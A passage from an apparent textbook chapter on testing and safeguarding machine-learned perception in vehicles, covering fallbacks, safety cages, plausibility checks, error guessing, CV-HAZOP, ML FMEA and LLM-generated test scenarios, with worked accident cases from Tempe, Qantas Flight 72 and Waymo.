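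Another response is to substitute a conservative value, the most dangerous one still possible. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the last accepted distance to a pedestrian was 40 m, accurate to within 1 m. If the pedestrian could be running towards the car at 10 m/s, the shortest possible distance starts at 39 m and falls by 2.5 m with each report. After six reports it is 24 m, and the braking function, which acts below 25 m, brakes the car. A short gap in the reports therefore has no effect, and a longer one makes the car brake without a separate rule.

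The conservative value depends on the function that uses it. While a car's battery is charging, it is safer to assume that the battery is nearly full, because the danger is overcharging. When the car calculates its remaining range, it is safer to assume that the battery is nearly empty. The software may therefore have to send different substitute values to different functions.

The car can also switch to a simpler component, such as a program that brakes for any large object the radar detects ahead. This program cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a post, but it doesn't need to if the object is in the way. The simpler component helps only if it works in the conditions that caused the network's error, and some conditions impair both.

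If the network may be unreliable for longer, the car can degrade its function by doing less or acting more cautiously. Slowing from 25 to 15 m/s reduces the braking distance at 7 m/s² from 45 to 16 m, so the car needs correct distances over a much shorter range. But the braking function needs a signal that something is wrong, because a held value of 40 m looks the same as a measured one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a component explicitly report an "unknown" or degraded status when its assumptions fail, along with its confidence and the source of the value.

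The last resort is a safe state, in which the system can remain without causing harm. For a car, this usually means standing still. Stopping in the middle lane of a motorway is not safe, so the car may need a working sensor and enough control to reach the hard shoulder before it stops.

Engineers also have to decide when the system may use the network's output again after an alarm. If one good output is enough, the system may switch back and forth several times a second. But if the network stays shut out for the rest of the journey, a few seconds of low sun can disable the function for hours.

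### Safety cages and Simplex

A safety cage is a set of limits, programmed as ordinary software, on the output of a learned component. The cage leaves outputs within the limits unchanged and blocks or changes any others. For example, a cage around a steering network might limit sideways acceleration to 3 m/s². At 25 m/s, it would block any turn with a radius of less than 208 m, regardless of the network's input.

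Prebet and colleagues illustrate the idea with a very simple car, which must stay at a position p greater than zero. The controller chooses a velocity v at least once every T seconds, and the monitor accepts the choice if

p + Tv > 0

With p = 5 m and T = 0.5 s, the monitor accepts −8 m/s, which leaves the car at 1 m, and rejects −12 m/s, which would take it to −1 m. If the controller needed 0.7 s between decisions, the accepted −8 m/s would take the car to −0.6 m. T must therefore include any time spent waiting for confirmation.

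The condition also depends on the position p being correct. If a network reported the position as 10 m instead of 5 m, the monitor would accept −12 m/s. Checking the commands offers little protection against a wrong position, so the position needs its own check.

The Simplex architecture adds a complete second controller. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, a high-performance learned controller normally runs the system. If a monitor detects unsafe behaviour, a switch hands control to a simpler, verified controller. In their scheme, testing supplies the monitor's thresholds and the list of failures it should look for. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't measure how well this works.

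The system has to hand over to the simpler controller while that controller can still prevent the accident. If the simpler controller brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 45 m to stop from 25 m/s. If detecting and confirming the problem takes 0.3 s, the vehicle travels another 7.5 m, so the switch is too late when the problem first becomes detectable less than about 52 m from the obstacle.

Some systems have no safe fallback. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car on a narrow bridge may have nowhere to go. Prebet and colleagues point out that engineers can use a network where there is no obvious fallback if they verify it before use. Verification requires a property that they can state and prove, such as the condition for a safe braking command, so it is not an option for most of what the camera network does. The remaining choices are to add independent sensors, use a restricted mode with smaller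 demands, narrow the operational design domain, or not use the network for that function.

Many developers have used a human as the fallback, and this can fail too.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

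The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. After each change, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. It therefore treated her as stationary, or as travelling along the next lane, while she walked towards the path of the car.

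The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 70 km/h. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. During this second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator to take over. The operator got no warning when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it was concerned about false alarms, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently.

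When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, a different rule applied. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the system was to sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the speed of the impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

Without the delay, the alert would have come a second earlier, but the other rule would still have prevented hard braking. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the delay began. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², more than the permitted 7 m/s².

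Removing both rules would have lowered the impact speed by only about 10 km/h, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, the car would have needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach the full permitted braking of 7 m/s². Without this limit, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 28 km/h.

The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It criticised Uber for combining the delay with the rule against braking to reduce an impact, and for doing too little to make up for the resulting risk. The main safeguard was the operator, who was watching a television programme on her phone. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The agency also noted that people are very poor at monitoring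 automation that rarely fails.

The car already had a simpler fallback, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving to avoid possible interference between the radars. When Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a standard car of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce an impact, and let braking increase by up to 20 m/s² per second, up from 5. It also kept Volvo's system active. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but this is weak evidence about how many would occur at the earlier maximum of 45 mph, because the later tests were limited to 25 mph (40 km/h).

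The crash shows how the rules around an unreliable component can make its errors more dangerous, but it shows less about learned components themselves. The NTSB mentions machine learning as part of developing such systems but doesn't trace the wrong classifications to a particular trained network, and one crash gives no error rate. The changing classifications were themselves a warning, because a real object doesn't alternate between being a vehicle and something else. A check for such changes could have slowed the car more than two seconds before the impact, but the investigation doesn't show how often the check would have slowed it unnecessarily.

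### Testing a check

Testers can use ordinary boundary-value testing on a plausibility check. When the example car drives at 25 m/s behind another vehicle, the limits on the change in distance over a tenth of a second are −4.5 and +6.5 m, so they try values such as −4.4, −4.5 and −4.6 m. They repeat this at other speeds, such as 10 m/s, where the limits are −3 and +8 m.

If a check remembers earlier values, counts violations or holds a value for a set time, testers also have to feed it sequences of reports with errors added, which is a form of fault injection. Each test needs an expected reaction and a deadline for that reaction.

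The deadline, like the tolerance for bad frames, should come from an analysis of the vehicle. Suppose the analysis shows that the braking function can tolerate an error of up to 5 m indefinitely and a larger one for 0.3 s. For a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 25 m/s, the tests might include these:

| Injected error | Expected reaction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One report 20 m too long | Discard it and use a predicted distance | Before the braking function uses the report |
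| Every report 20 m too long from some moment on | Declare the network unreliable and slow down | 0.3 s |
| Distance frozen at its last value | Declare the network unreliable and slow down | 0.5 s |
| Drift of 0.5 m per report | Declare the network unreliable and slow down | 1.3 s |
| Constant bias of 3 m | None required | None |

The frozen value gets 0.5 s because its error reaches 5 m in 0.2 s, while the drift takes 1 s to reach that size.

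The test in which every reported distance is 20 m too long can reveal a weakness in the rate check. Suppose the check compares each report with the last accepted one and declares the network unreliable after three violations in a row. It rejects the first wrong report, where the distance has risen by 17.5 m against a limit of 6.5 m, and the second, where the rise is 15 m and the limit for 0.2 s is 11 m. In the third, the rise is 12.5 m, but the limit for 0.3 s is 15.5 m, because a vehicle travelling at 70 m/s could have got that far. The check therefore accepts the wrong distance, resets its count and never declares the network unreliable.

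In this design, only a jump of more than 23 m produces three violations. Testing each limit separately would not reveal this, because every limit is correct. A comparison with a radar would detect the 20 m error on all three reports, as well as the frozen value and the drift.

Testers also need true but unusual inputs that the check must accept. For example, when a car from the next lane moves into the gap ahead, the distance to the nearest vehicle may fall from 40 to 15 m between two reports. The 15 m reading is correct and urgent, but the rate check will reject it if the tracking software gives the new vehicle the identity of the old one. Other useful cases are a correct report after a missing one, a vehicle braking as hard as it physically can, and a road that falls away over a crest. These tests need deadlines, because accepting the 15 m reading after half a second may be too late.

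### Qantas Flight 72

*In-flight upset* (2011), an investigation report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes an accident in which a check failed at the moment a held value expired. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members.

The flight control computers used the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, to prevent a stall. If the angle became too large, they pushed the nose down. Three units supplied this angle. The computers normally used the average of the values from units 1 and 2, and compared the values from all three to find errors. On this flight, unit 1 began to send brief wrong values, called spikes, and marked them as valid.

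The computers checked the values 25 times a second. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the median of the three, they held the last valid value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight. The failure then happened as follows:

1. A spike from unit 1 started the 1.2-second hold, with the angle at 2.3 degrees.
2. The spike ended within a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
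3. When the hold ended, the computers used the next values without comparing them with the median and without their usual limit on the rate of change. Unit 1 was sending another spike at that moment, of 50.6 degrees.
4. The average of 50.6 and 2.3 degrees was about 26 degrees, which looked like an imminent stall. The computers moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, to push the nose down.

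For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' control inputs had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft dropped 690 feet before they recovered it, and it pitched down again less than three minutes later.

The aircraft's computers applied a range check to the combined value and switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections if it fell outside −10 to +30 degrees. The average of 26 degrees passed, although the 50.6 degrees from unit 1 would have failed the same check. ATSB lists several measures that, in hindsight, would have prevented the problem or reduced its effect, including range checks on the separate inputs and a comparison of the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch.

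Redundant software did not prevent the first dive either. Different teams had programmed each computer's two channels from the same specification. Both channels followed the same rule for the end of the hold, so both accepted the spike. They disagreed only because they read the sensors at slightly different times, and the computers reacted to this disagreement after the aircraft had begun to pitch down.

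Airbus had introduced the hold in the early 1990s to fix a different problem. On a test flight, two sensors on the same side of the aircraft were temporarily wrong, and the software rejected the correct one on the other side. The safety assessment of the new design covered steadily growing errors and spikes from one unit, but not two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. It concluded that the design could handle the cases it covered. The supplier's analysis of how the unit could fail did not include repeated spikes, and neither company had seen them before.

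The ATSB concluded that the engineers could probably have found the weakness by systematically examining all types of input in each operating mode, especially in the transitions between modes. It acknowledged that this would be difficult for a whole flight control system but more justifiable for a change to a small part. For this check, a tester would first have to think of trying two spikes, but could then vary the length of each from one to 24 samples and the interval between their starts from one to 50 samples. A computer could run all 28,800 combinations quickly.

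The aircraft's service record gave little warning of the 2008 accident. In September 2006, the same fault had caused false stall warnings for 30 minutes without any reported effect on the flight path. In over 28 million hours of flying, the accident was the only known case in which incorrect data from one unit made this type of aircraft pitch down.

The accident shows that a check can create a hazard through what it does after detecting an error. No learned component was involved, so the accident provides no evidence about how networks fail. The same design could be worse with a network, because a network's errors may recur far more often than an aircraft sensor's faults. If a network is wrong in 10 per cent of the frames in a difficult scene, and a check holds the last value and then accepts the next value unchecked, about one hold in ten will end on a wrong value.

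### Injected errors and real ones

A check that detects nearly all injected errors may miss most real ones, one reason being that testers choose the sizes of the errors they inject. For example, if they inject jumps spread evenly over sizes up to 50 m, a check that catches those above 9 m detects 82 per cent of them. If nine out of ten of the network's real jumps are smaller than 9 m, the same check detects only 10 per cent of the real jumps.

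Injected errors can also be less internally consistent than real ones. To imitate the network's error with crouching pedestrians, a tester might take a recording of a standing adult at 15 m and double the distance. The image box stays the same, so a person 1.7 m tall now appears to be 3.4 m tall, and the height check rejects the report. When the network makes an equally large distance error with someone who is crouching, the apparent height is normal and the report passes. The check would therefore detect every injected error of this kind and none of the real ones.

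Testers can easily simulate a frozen value by repeating one number exactly, and a program can detect it by looking for identical reports. But a network that fails to detect that a vehicle is getting closer might report 40.1, 39.8 and 40.2 m, which this program would miss. Testers also tend to add errors to clear recordings in which the second sensor works perfectly, whereas a real error may occur in fog that affects both sensors.

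Changing the images instead of the reported distances is more realistic, because the network then produces its own combination of box, class and distance. But the result still depends on which changes the testers choose. A better test replays errors that the network made on recordings with ground truth, along with all other sensor data from the same time. Such errors may be scarce. If a team has 12 unrelated examples and the check catches nine, the measured detection rate is 75 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 43 to 95 per cent.

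## How field experience becomes a list of suspected failures

A team with only 12 recorded errors has to look for more, and error guessing helps it decide where. The computer scientist Glenford Myers first documented the technique in his 1979 book *The Art of Software Testing*. He described it as an intuitive method that relies on the tester's experience, and he listed a few situations that cause trouble in many programs.

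Testers try the value zero because a program may divide by it. They also try the empty case. A function that averages the last five distances reported by the camera network may work until the network has reported none, and then divide by zero. Testers also try invalid inputs, such as a negative distance or a missing file.

Later testers made error guessing more systematic by listing likely defects and failures, often with the help of published catalogues of common software errors, and designing a test for each. Enoiu and Feldt (2026), in *Test Design and Review Argumentation in AI-Assisted Test Generation*, note that the syllabus for a widely used testing certificate classes error guessing as experience-based, unlike techniques based on the specification or the structure of the code.

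For a learned component, the procedure might look like this:

1. Collect failures of similar systems, with the conditions in which each one happened.
2. Propose a mechanism for each failure.
3. Decide whether the new system could share that mechanism.
4. Look for other conditions within the operational design domain that would set off the same mechanism.
5. Work out what the error would do to the vehicle, and rank the guesses.
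6. Test them, and keep the results, including the guesses that turned out to be wrong.

The second step, identifying the mechanism behind a failure, matters most because it determines what else to test. Suppose a network estimated twice the true distance to a man tying his shoe beside a red van. If his posture caused the error, the tester should also try people sitting on the kerb, kneeling beside a wheel or using a wheelchair, but those tests won't expose the fault if the van caused it. When the team can't tell which was responsible, it should write down both mechanisms and test them separately.

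### What takes the place of zero

Anyone can explain why zero is dangerous to a program that divides. The weak points of a trained network depend on its data and its sensor, so the usual suspects are different:

- **Rare appearances.** A network has seen few people who are crouching, carrying a mattress or wearing a costume.
- **Confusing backgrounds.** ICCV Daily (2023), a newsletter from a computer-vision conference, describes a network that mistook 25 per cent of small orange minivans for snowplows when they were seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. Another network classified 99 per cent of the same samples correctly, so a failure of one network is only a suspicion about the next.
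- **Combinations of poor conditions.** If 5 per cent of the training images show night, 4 per cent show rain and 2 per cent show a crouching person, and the three are unrelated, a set of 100,000 images contains about four crouching people on a rainy night.
- **Labelling mistakes.** Annotators may draw one box around a cyclist and the bicycle in some images and two boxes in others. If the same annotators label the test images, the network can repeat their mistakes and still score well.
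- **Sensor ageing.** Lenses get scratched and brackets bend.
- **Shifts between training and use.** A manufacturer may mount the camera higher in a new model, or electric scooters may appear on the streets after the team has collected its data. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, treat inputs that are unlike the training data but inside the operational design domain as a defect class of their own.

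A tester can often estimate how large the suspected error would be. For example, if the bracket of a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels sags by half a degree, everything in the image moves up by about 9 pixels. If the camera is 1.3 m above the road and the network estimates distance from the position of a person's feet, someone 15 m away appears to be 16.7 m away, which hardly matters, but someone 50 m away appears to be 75 m away. The tester therefore knows to look for this error at long range.

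### Where the experience comes from

The basic reason for using past failures is that flaws found in earlier systems under comparable conditions are likely to cause problems in new ones too, according to a project summary by the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT, 2014). But it is hard to judge whether conditions are comparable, and every source of experience leaves some failures out.

Accident investigations are the most thorough source. The investigation of the 2018 crash in Tempe, described earlier, found that Uber's software discarded a woman's earlier positions each time it changed its classification of her. A tester could suspect from this that the network will keep changing its classification of a person who is pushing something, such as a bicycle, a pram or a shopping trolley. The tester could also suspect, more broadly, that the tracking software will lose track of anyone whose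 classification changes, whatever the reason.

The 2008 Qantas accident also gives testers reason to suspect that a second brief error may arrive just as the system stops holding the last good value. Low sun between roadside trees could produce this pattern. If the trees are 10 m apart, a car travelling at 25 m/s gets a flash every 0.4 seconds. If the system also holds values for 0.4 seconds, each hold may end during the next flash.

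Official reports cover failures that caused damage or worried a regulator, and they often appear a year or more later, when the software has changed. They also tend to cover unusual failures, such as two driverless cars hitting the same towed pickup truck, and may never include a network that performs slightly worse at dusk.

Interventions during test drives are more plentiful and much more recent. A safety driver takes over, the car saves its recordings, and engineers look at them the same week. But the driver can only react to what the car does. If the network reports 30 m for a pedestrian who is 15 m away on the pavement, the car has no reason to brake at either distance, so nobody notices the error. Drivers also take over early in places that look dangerous, such as outside a school, so these places may be overrepresented. And test drives in a dry city won't lead engineers to suspect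 failures in snow.

Near misses outnumber accidents, but a car can record them only after someone defines what counts as one. Suppose the car saves a recording whenever it brakes harder than 4 m/s². This will capture cases in which it detected a pedestrian late and braked hard. But if the car never detects a pedestrian, who then jumps back onto the kerb, it won't brake or save a recording, so the worst errors will be missing from the list of suspected failures.

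Service records are the best source on ageing, since they show how often workshops replace or realign cameras and after how many kilometres. They are a poor source on functional insufficiencies, because these can occur without a broken part. If the system fails to detect a crouching child, for example, the mechanic finds nothing broken and writes "no fault found" without mentioning the child.

Earlier projects provide examples of failures that outsiders never heard about, often with the cause. But these failures occurred with the old camera and the old network, and may not occur with the new ones. Engineers also tend to remember the bugs that took weeks to find, which aren't necessarily the dangerous ones.

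Expert interviews are quick and can uncover failures that nobody wrote down, but vivid and recent cases come to mind first. It helps to interview experts separately before they discuss their lists, because the overlap then gives a rough estimate of how many failures they missed. If one expert names 20 suspected failures and another names 15, with 6 in common, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. Together they named 29, so they missed about 21. The estimate assumes that the experts think independently and that every failure is equally easy to think of. Colleagues from the same team share habits and blind spots, so the real number of missing failures is probably higher.

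### Guide words

A more systematic aid comes from the chemical industry. In a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), engineers divide a plant into parts, list the parameters of each part, and combine every parameter with a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For example, when they combine "more" with "pressure", they consider what happens if the pressure is too high. They therefore have to consider cases that their own experience would not have brought up.

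In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They modelled vision as a flow of information in which light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets objects, enters the camera and becomes data in an algorithm. Some information can be lost at each stage. They divided the flow into seven locations with a total of 52 parameters, and used 17 guide words. Seven are the standard guide words, and the rest concern space and time, such as "close" and "faster".

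This gave 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. For each one, several people independently wrote down what it could mean, what would follow and how it could harm the result, and then compared notes. Some combinations had several meanings and others had none. The final list has 947 entries, including these:

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Overexposure of lit objects |
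| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The algorithm takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Objects stand in a regular pattern | The algorithm confuses one object with another |
| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Detail disappears in the dark |

Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the work took nine experts a year. A team with a single network can do a smaller version. For the example car, combining "less" with "height of a pedestrian" leads to crouching people and toddlers. "Part of" leads to people whose legs are behind a parked car, and "as well as" leads to a man with a child on his shoulders. The team can list these cases even if no member has seen a network fail on them.

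The method has trouble with combinations of conditions. The list's 947 entries form almost 448,000 pairs, more than any team will discuss. The list also gives no frequencies, so it doesn't show that a crack through the middle of the lens is rarer than ordinary glare.

### Do the listed hazards cause errors?

Zendel and colleagues tested the list on stereo vision, in which an algorithm calculates distance from the differences between two cameras' images. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to this task, excluded 552, and could not decide on 106 from the images alone. They then searched three public datasets for the relevant hazards. The dataset with the best coverage, 194 image pairs of road scenes, contained 76 of them, about a quarter. The two indoor datasets contained 57 and 34.

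To test whether the hazards increased errors, the experts outlined the affected areas in the images, and six stereo algorithms processed the images. A pixel counted as wrong if its result was off by more than two pixels. The error rate in the outlined areas was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate for the whole image, and averaged about 1.6 times over the 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the small size of the areas did not explain the higher rate.

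This is decent evidence that the experts had found difficult places. It is weaker evidence that the checklist helped, because the study did not compare them with experts who marked difficult areas without one. Someone who knows stereo vision will mark a blank white wall as difficult even without a checklist.

In the road scenes, the ground truth came from a laser scanner, which covered about 46 per cent of the pixels overall but only 37 per cent of those in the outlined areas. Reflections, glass and very dark surfaces disturb the scanner as well as the cameras. The reference measurement may therefore be missing where a tester has good reason to suspect a failure.

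The first list's general wording led different people to interpret it differently, so Zendel, Honauer and colleagues rewrote it for stereo vision in a follow-up, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017). The new list has 117 entries, each stating what an image must show. The team found 48 of these in the existing datasets but no examples of another 50. For the remaining 19, apparently the ground truth was missing, the affected area was too small or the analysts disagreed.

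The missing entries included dried mud on one lens, one camera slightly out of focus, and a cloud of pollen or small leaves that hides the whole scene. The first two will affect a car's cameras after a few winters. Images with listed hazards again clustered among the hardest for all the algorithms tested.

Most of those algorithms were conventional programs, so the studies say little about trained networks. Later work by some of the same researchers helps here. *WildDash* presents a set of road scenes from dashboard cameras around the world, built so that testers can trace a failed test back to a named visual risk. The benchmark compares a network's score on images with no, little or much of a hazard:

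impact = min(low, high) / max(none, low) − 1

If a network scores 50 per cent without the hazard, 48 with a little of it and 40 with a lot, the impact is 40 / 50 − 1, or −20 per cent. The results that WildDash publishes for three networks that label every pixel include the following losses:

| Hazard | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| Overexposure | 7 to 15% |
| Underexposure | 20 to 28% |
| Particles in the air | 22 to 42% |
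| Effects on the windscreen | 33 to 39% |

Overexposure is the standard example of a HAZOP entry, but it reduced performance the least of these four hazards. A dirty or wet windscreen deserves more of the testers' time. These results are for labelling pixels, though, and the ranking might differ for a network that estimates distance.

Teams can also use such a list to find suitable recordings. Zendel (2022), in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, describes experimental classifiers that pick out frames with visual hazards while a team is building a dataset, and reports that adding such frames improved results on difficult scenes. Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, recommends the same preselection for raw recordings. Preselection saves people from looking through thousands of hours of ordinary driving, but the classifier will tend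 to miss hazards that look unlike those in its training data.

### Failures that start in the training process

CV-HAZOP starts from the scene and the camera, while another approach starts from how developers built the network. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an old engineering method in which a team asks how each step of a design or process could fail, why, and with what effect. In 2025, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues applied it to machine learning in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. They work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles, and TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company.

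One approach divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model. For each step, a ready-made table lists possible failures, causes and countermeasures. For example, if data collection takes too long, the training images may come from the wrong season. If a team tests a model on data derived from the training set, the results look better than they should.

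The team then gives each failure three ratings and multiplies them:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The ratings usually run from 1 to 10, and a high detection rating means the failure is hard to detect. A team might rate a shortage of crouching people in the training set 9 × 6 × 7 = 378. Lost data packets, which software can easily count, might get 5 × 6 × 2 = 60.

Ranking failures by the product of their severity, occurrence and detection scores can put a minor nuisance ahead of a failure that could kill someone. If the potentially fatal failure is rare and fairly easy to detect, it might score 10 × 2 × 4 = 80, while the nuisance scores 4 × 5 × 5 = 100. It is safer to sort by severity first and use the product only to rank failures of similar severity.

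The table is meant to improve the development process, but a tester can also use it to guess at failures. One entry concerns sensors whose clocks disagree. Suppose a lidar supplied the training distances, and each reading was actually taken 0.1 seconds after the image. If the recording car was approaching a stationary vehicle at 25 m/s, the training distances would be 2.5 m too short. In town, at 10 m/s, they would be 1 m too short. The tester should therefore suspect that the network reports distances that are too short in motorway scenes, and should check this with a different recording system, because test data with the same delay would make the wrong distances look right.

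Some of the remedies in the paper only loosely match the failures they are paired with. Schmitt and colleagues recommend tuning an algorithm's settings when the wrong algorithm was chosen, and documenting changes to the data when the input features were badly chosen. Documentation may help someone find the mistake later, but it doesn't prevent it. Labelling isn't one of the eleven steps, although they mention cleaning faulty labels under preprocessing. A team that relies on people to draw boxes around pedestrians should add a labelling step. Schmitt and colleagues include no worked project and leave demonstrating the benefits to later work.

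The failures fall into three groups: problems with the data, limits of the model and problems in deployment. This simple fault taxonomy helps testers notice when a whole kind of failure is missing from their list. For example, if 40 guesses all concern unusual pedestrians, the testers have not yet considered what happens when the network runs on the car's slower processor.

Sahu and Carlan sort failures by what testers can observe. At the level of results, a network can report an object that isn't there, put a real object in the wrong place or miss one altogether. At the level of data, a test set can fall short of a target for some measure of quality, such as how many combinations of conditions it covers. Their classes are an input to defect-based testing, which derives test cases from each class of defect. Such classes are better for sorting guesses than for producing them, because a class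 like "missed object" applies to every object detector and doesn't help testers choose which object to try.

### Scenarios written by language models

Language models are trained on many descriptions of failures, so they are an obvious tool for guessing what might go wrong. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, October 2026) describes a system that does this on a laptop, without sending any data to an outside company.

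The system under test was a simulated robot in a round room. It had to visit numbered tiles along the wall in the right order without hitting obstacles, which it sensed with seven lidar beams. It had learned to do so by trial and error in 15 million training scenarios.

The generating program works in a loop:

1. One language model reads descriptions of the room, the robot, its requirements and the task, and writes four scenarios as lists of coordinates.
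2. A second model criticises them, and the first revises them.
3. Ordinary software checks the format, and the simulator runs each scenario 50 times.
4. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, has more than 24 collisions or reaches less than 75 per cent of the tiles on average, the program asks for similar scenarios. Otherwise it asks for something new and includes short descriptions of recent scenarios, so that the model does not repeat them.

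Hodge and colleagues used two different models because a single model judged its own output too leniently. The model that produced the obstacles made them larger than the rules allowed when it had no description of the room, and put them on the robot's starting point when it had no description of the robot.

One study tested a robot in 512 generated scenarios and two sets of 512 random ones, with 25,600 runs for each method. The robot completed about 80 per cent of its runs in the random scenarios and fewer in the generated ones, where it also had more collisions and took longer paths. In the worst scenario, with obstacles crowded around the starting point, it had 89 collisions in 50 runs and ran out of time in 15 of them.

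The scenarios exposed failures of this robot. It does not recognise when it is boxed in, and either tries to get out until time runs out or pushes an obstacle aside. It also has no sensor at the back. These findings are useful for a simulated robot among stationary obstacles, but they don't show that the method would find errors in a real vehicle or a camera network.

The comparison with random scenarios also favours the language model. The model's rooms usually had 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allow, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, while the random sets used anywhere from 1 to 20 tiles. Rooms with more tiles and obstacles are harder however they are arranged, so a better baseline would have been random rooms with 10 obstacles and 20 tiles. Without that baseline, the results don't show how much of the difference came from the arrangement and how much from the number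 of obstacles and tiles.

The same imbalance may explain why the robot generally earned a higher reward in the generated scenarios even though it failed more often, a result that puzzled Hodge and colleagues. They suspect that the program sometimes made difficult scenarios easier when revising them. But the robot also earns a point for every correct tile, so a successful run with 20 tiles earns about twice as much as one with 10.

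The robot trained with five movable obstacles of the smallest size, while the tests allowed ten, up to three times as large. Some failures may only mean that the robot had never seen such a room. That is useful to know, but developers can learn it by comparing the training and test specifications. The list of triggering conditions also includes tiles behind gaps narrower than the robot, which may be out of reach for any controller, so someone has to confirm that success was possible before a tester counts a failure.

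The models' descriptions were a poor guide to difficulty. One scenario was supposed to block the most direct routes and require complex planning, but the robot had no collisions, timeouts or wrong tiles in it. The scenarios therefore had to be run, which took little computation for a robot with seven lidar beams. But for the pedestrian camera, the simulator would have to produce images realistic enough that the network fails for the same reasons as on the road.

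Hodge and colleagues found that the generated scenarios covered less of the room than the random ones, and recommend using both. Their advice seems right for any guessing, whether by people or programs.

### What to write down about each guess

An image of a person kneeling beside a van looks arbitrary to a reviewer who doesn't know why it is in the test set. Two years later the tester who added it may have left, and somebody will delete it to save time.

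Enoiu and Feldt propose that every test case carry a short argument with four parts: the goal it serves, the reason it is needed, the claim it is meant to support and the evidence a reviewer can inspect. In one of their examples, a test of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor sets two fault signals at once while a measured value is close to its limit. The specification does not define what should happen in this case. The reason for the test is experience from a related project, where such combinations may have caused unexpected behaviour, and the evidence includes that project's defect history.

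Enoiu and Feldt consider such records especially important when an AI system writes the tests, because it can easily produce plausible reasons that have no basis. A reason such as "Experience shows that networks confuse kneeling people with luggage" is of little use unless the record specifies which experience. They have not yet tried the template with practitioners, and they acknowledge that a well-formed argument can still be wrong.

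For error guessing, the reason needs more detail, because the next tester has to know which conditions to vary. Two records for the example car might look like this:

| | Crouching pedestrian | Person pushing a bicycle at night |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Count of postures in the training images; one recording from a test drive | Official investigation of the Tempe crash |
| Suspected mechanism | The network takes a low figure for a standing adult further away | The class keeps changing, and the tracking software discards earlier positions |
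| Conditions | Within 40 m, feet visible or hidden, by day and by night | Dark road, no crossing nearby, person walking across the car's path |
| Consequence | Distance up to twice the true value; the car brakes too late | The car predicts no collision until the last second |
| Priority | High: the error passes the range, rate and height checks | High at first; lower if the tracker keeps positions when the class changes |

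The source given for each suspected failure should be specific enough to look up, and the list should note when a guess came from a language model or one engineer's hunch. A hunch is a good enough reason to run a quick test, but not to spend a month on a test track.

The priority of a suspected failure depends partly on the plausibility checks. A sudden jump in distance, which the rate check would probably reject, needs less testing than an error of the same size that passes every check in the car. The order of the list may therefore change when someone changes a check.

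## Turning a suspected failure into test cases

A suspected failure becomes a test case once someone specifies the input, the conditions and the criterion for passing. The collisions of two driverless Waymo cars with the same towed pickup truck are a good starting point because Waymo described them in enough detail to build tests.

### The towed pickup in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight in the shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane to its right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left side touched the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.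 Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) adds that neither car was carrying riders.

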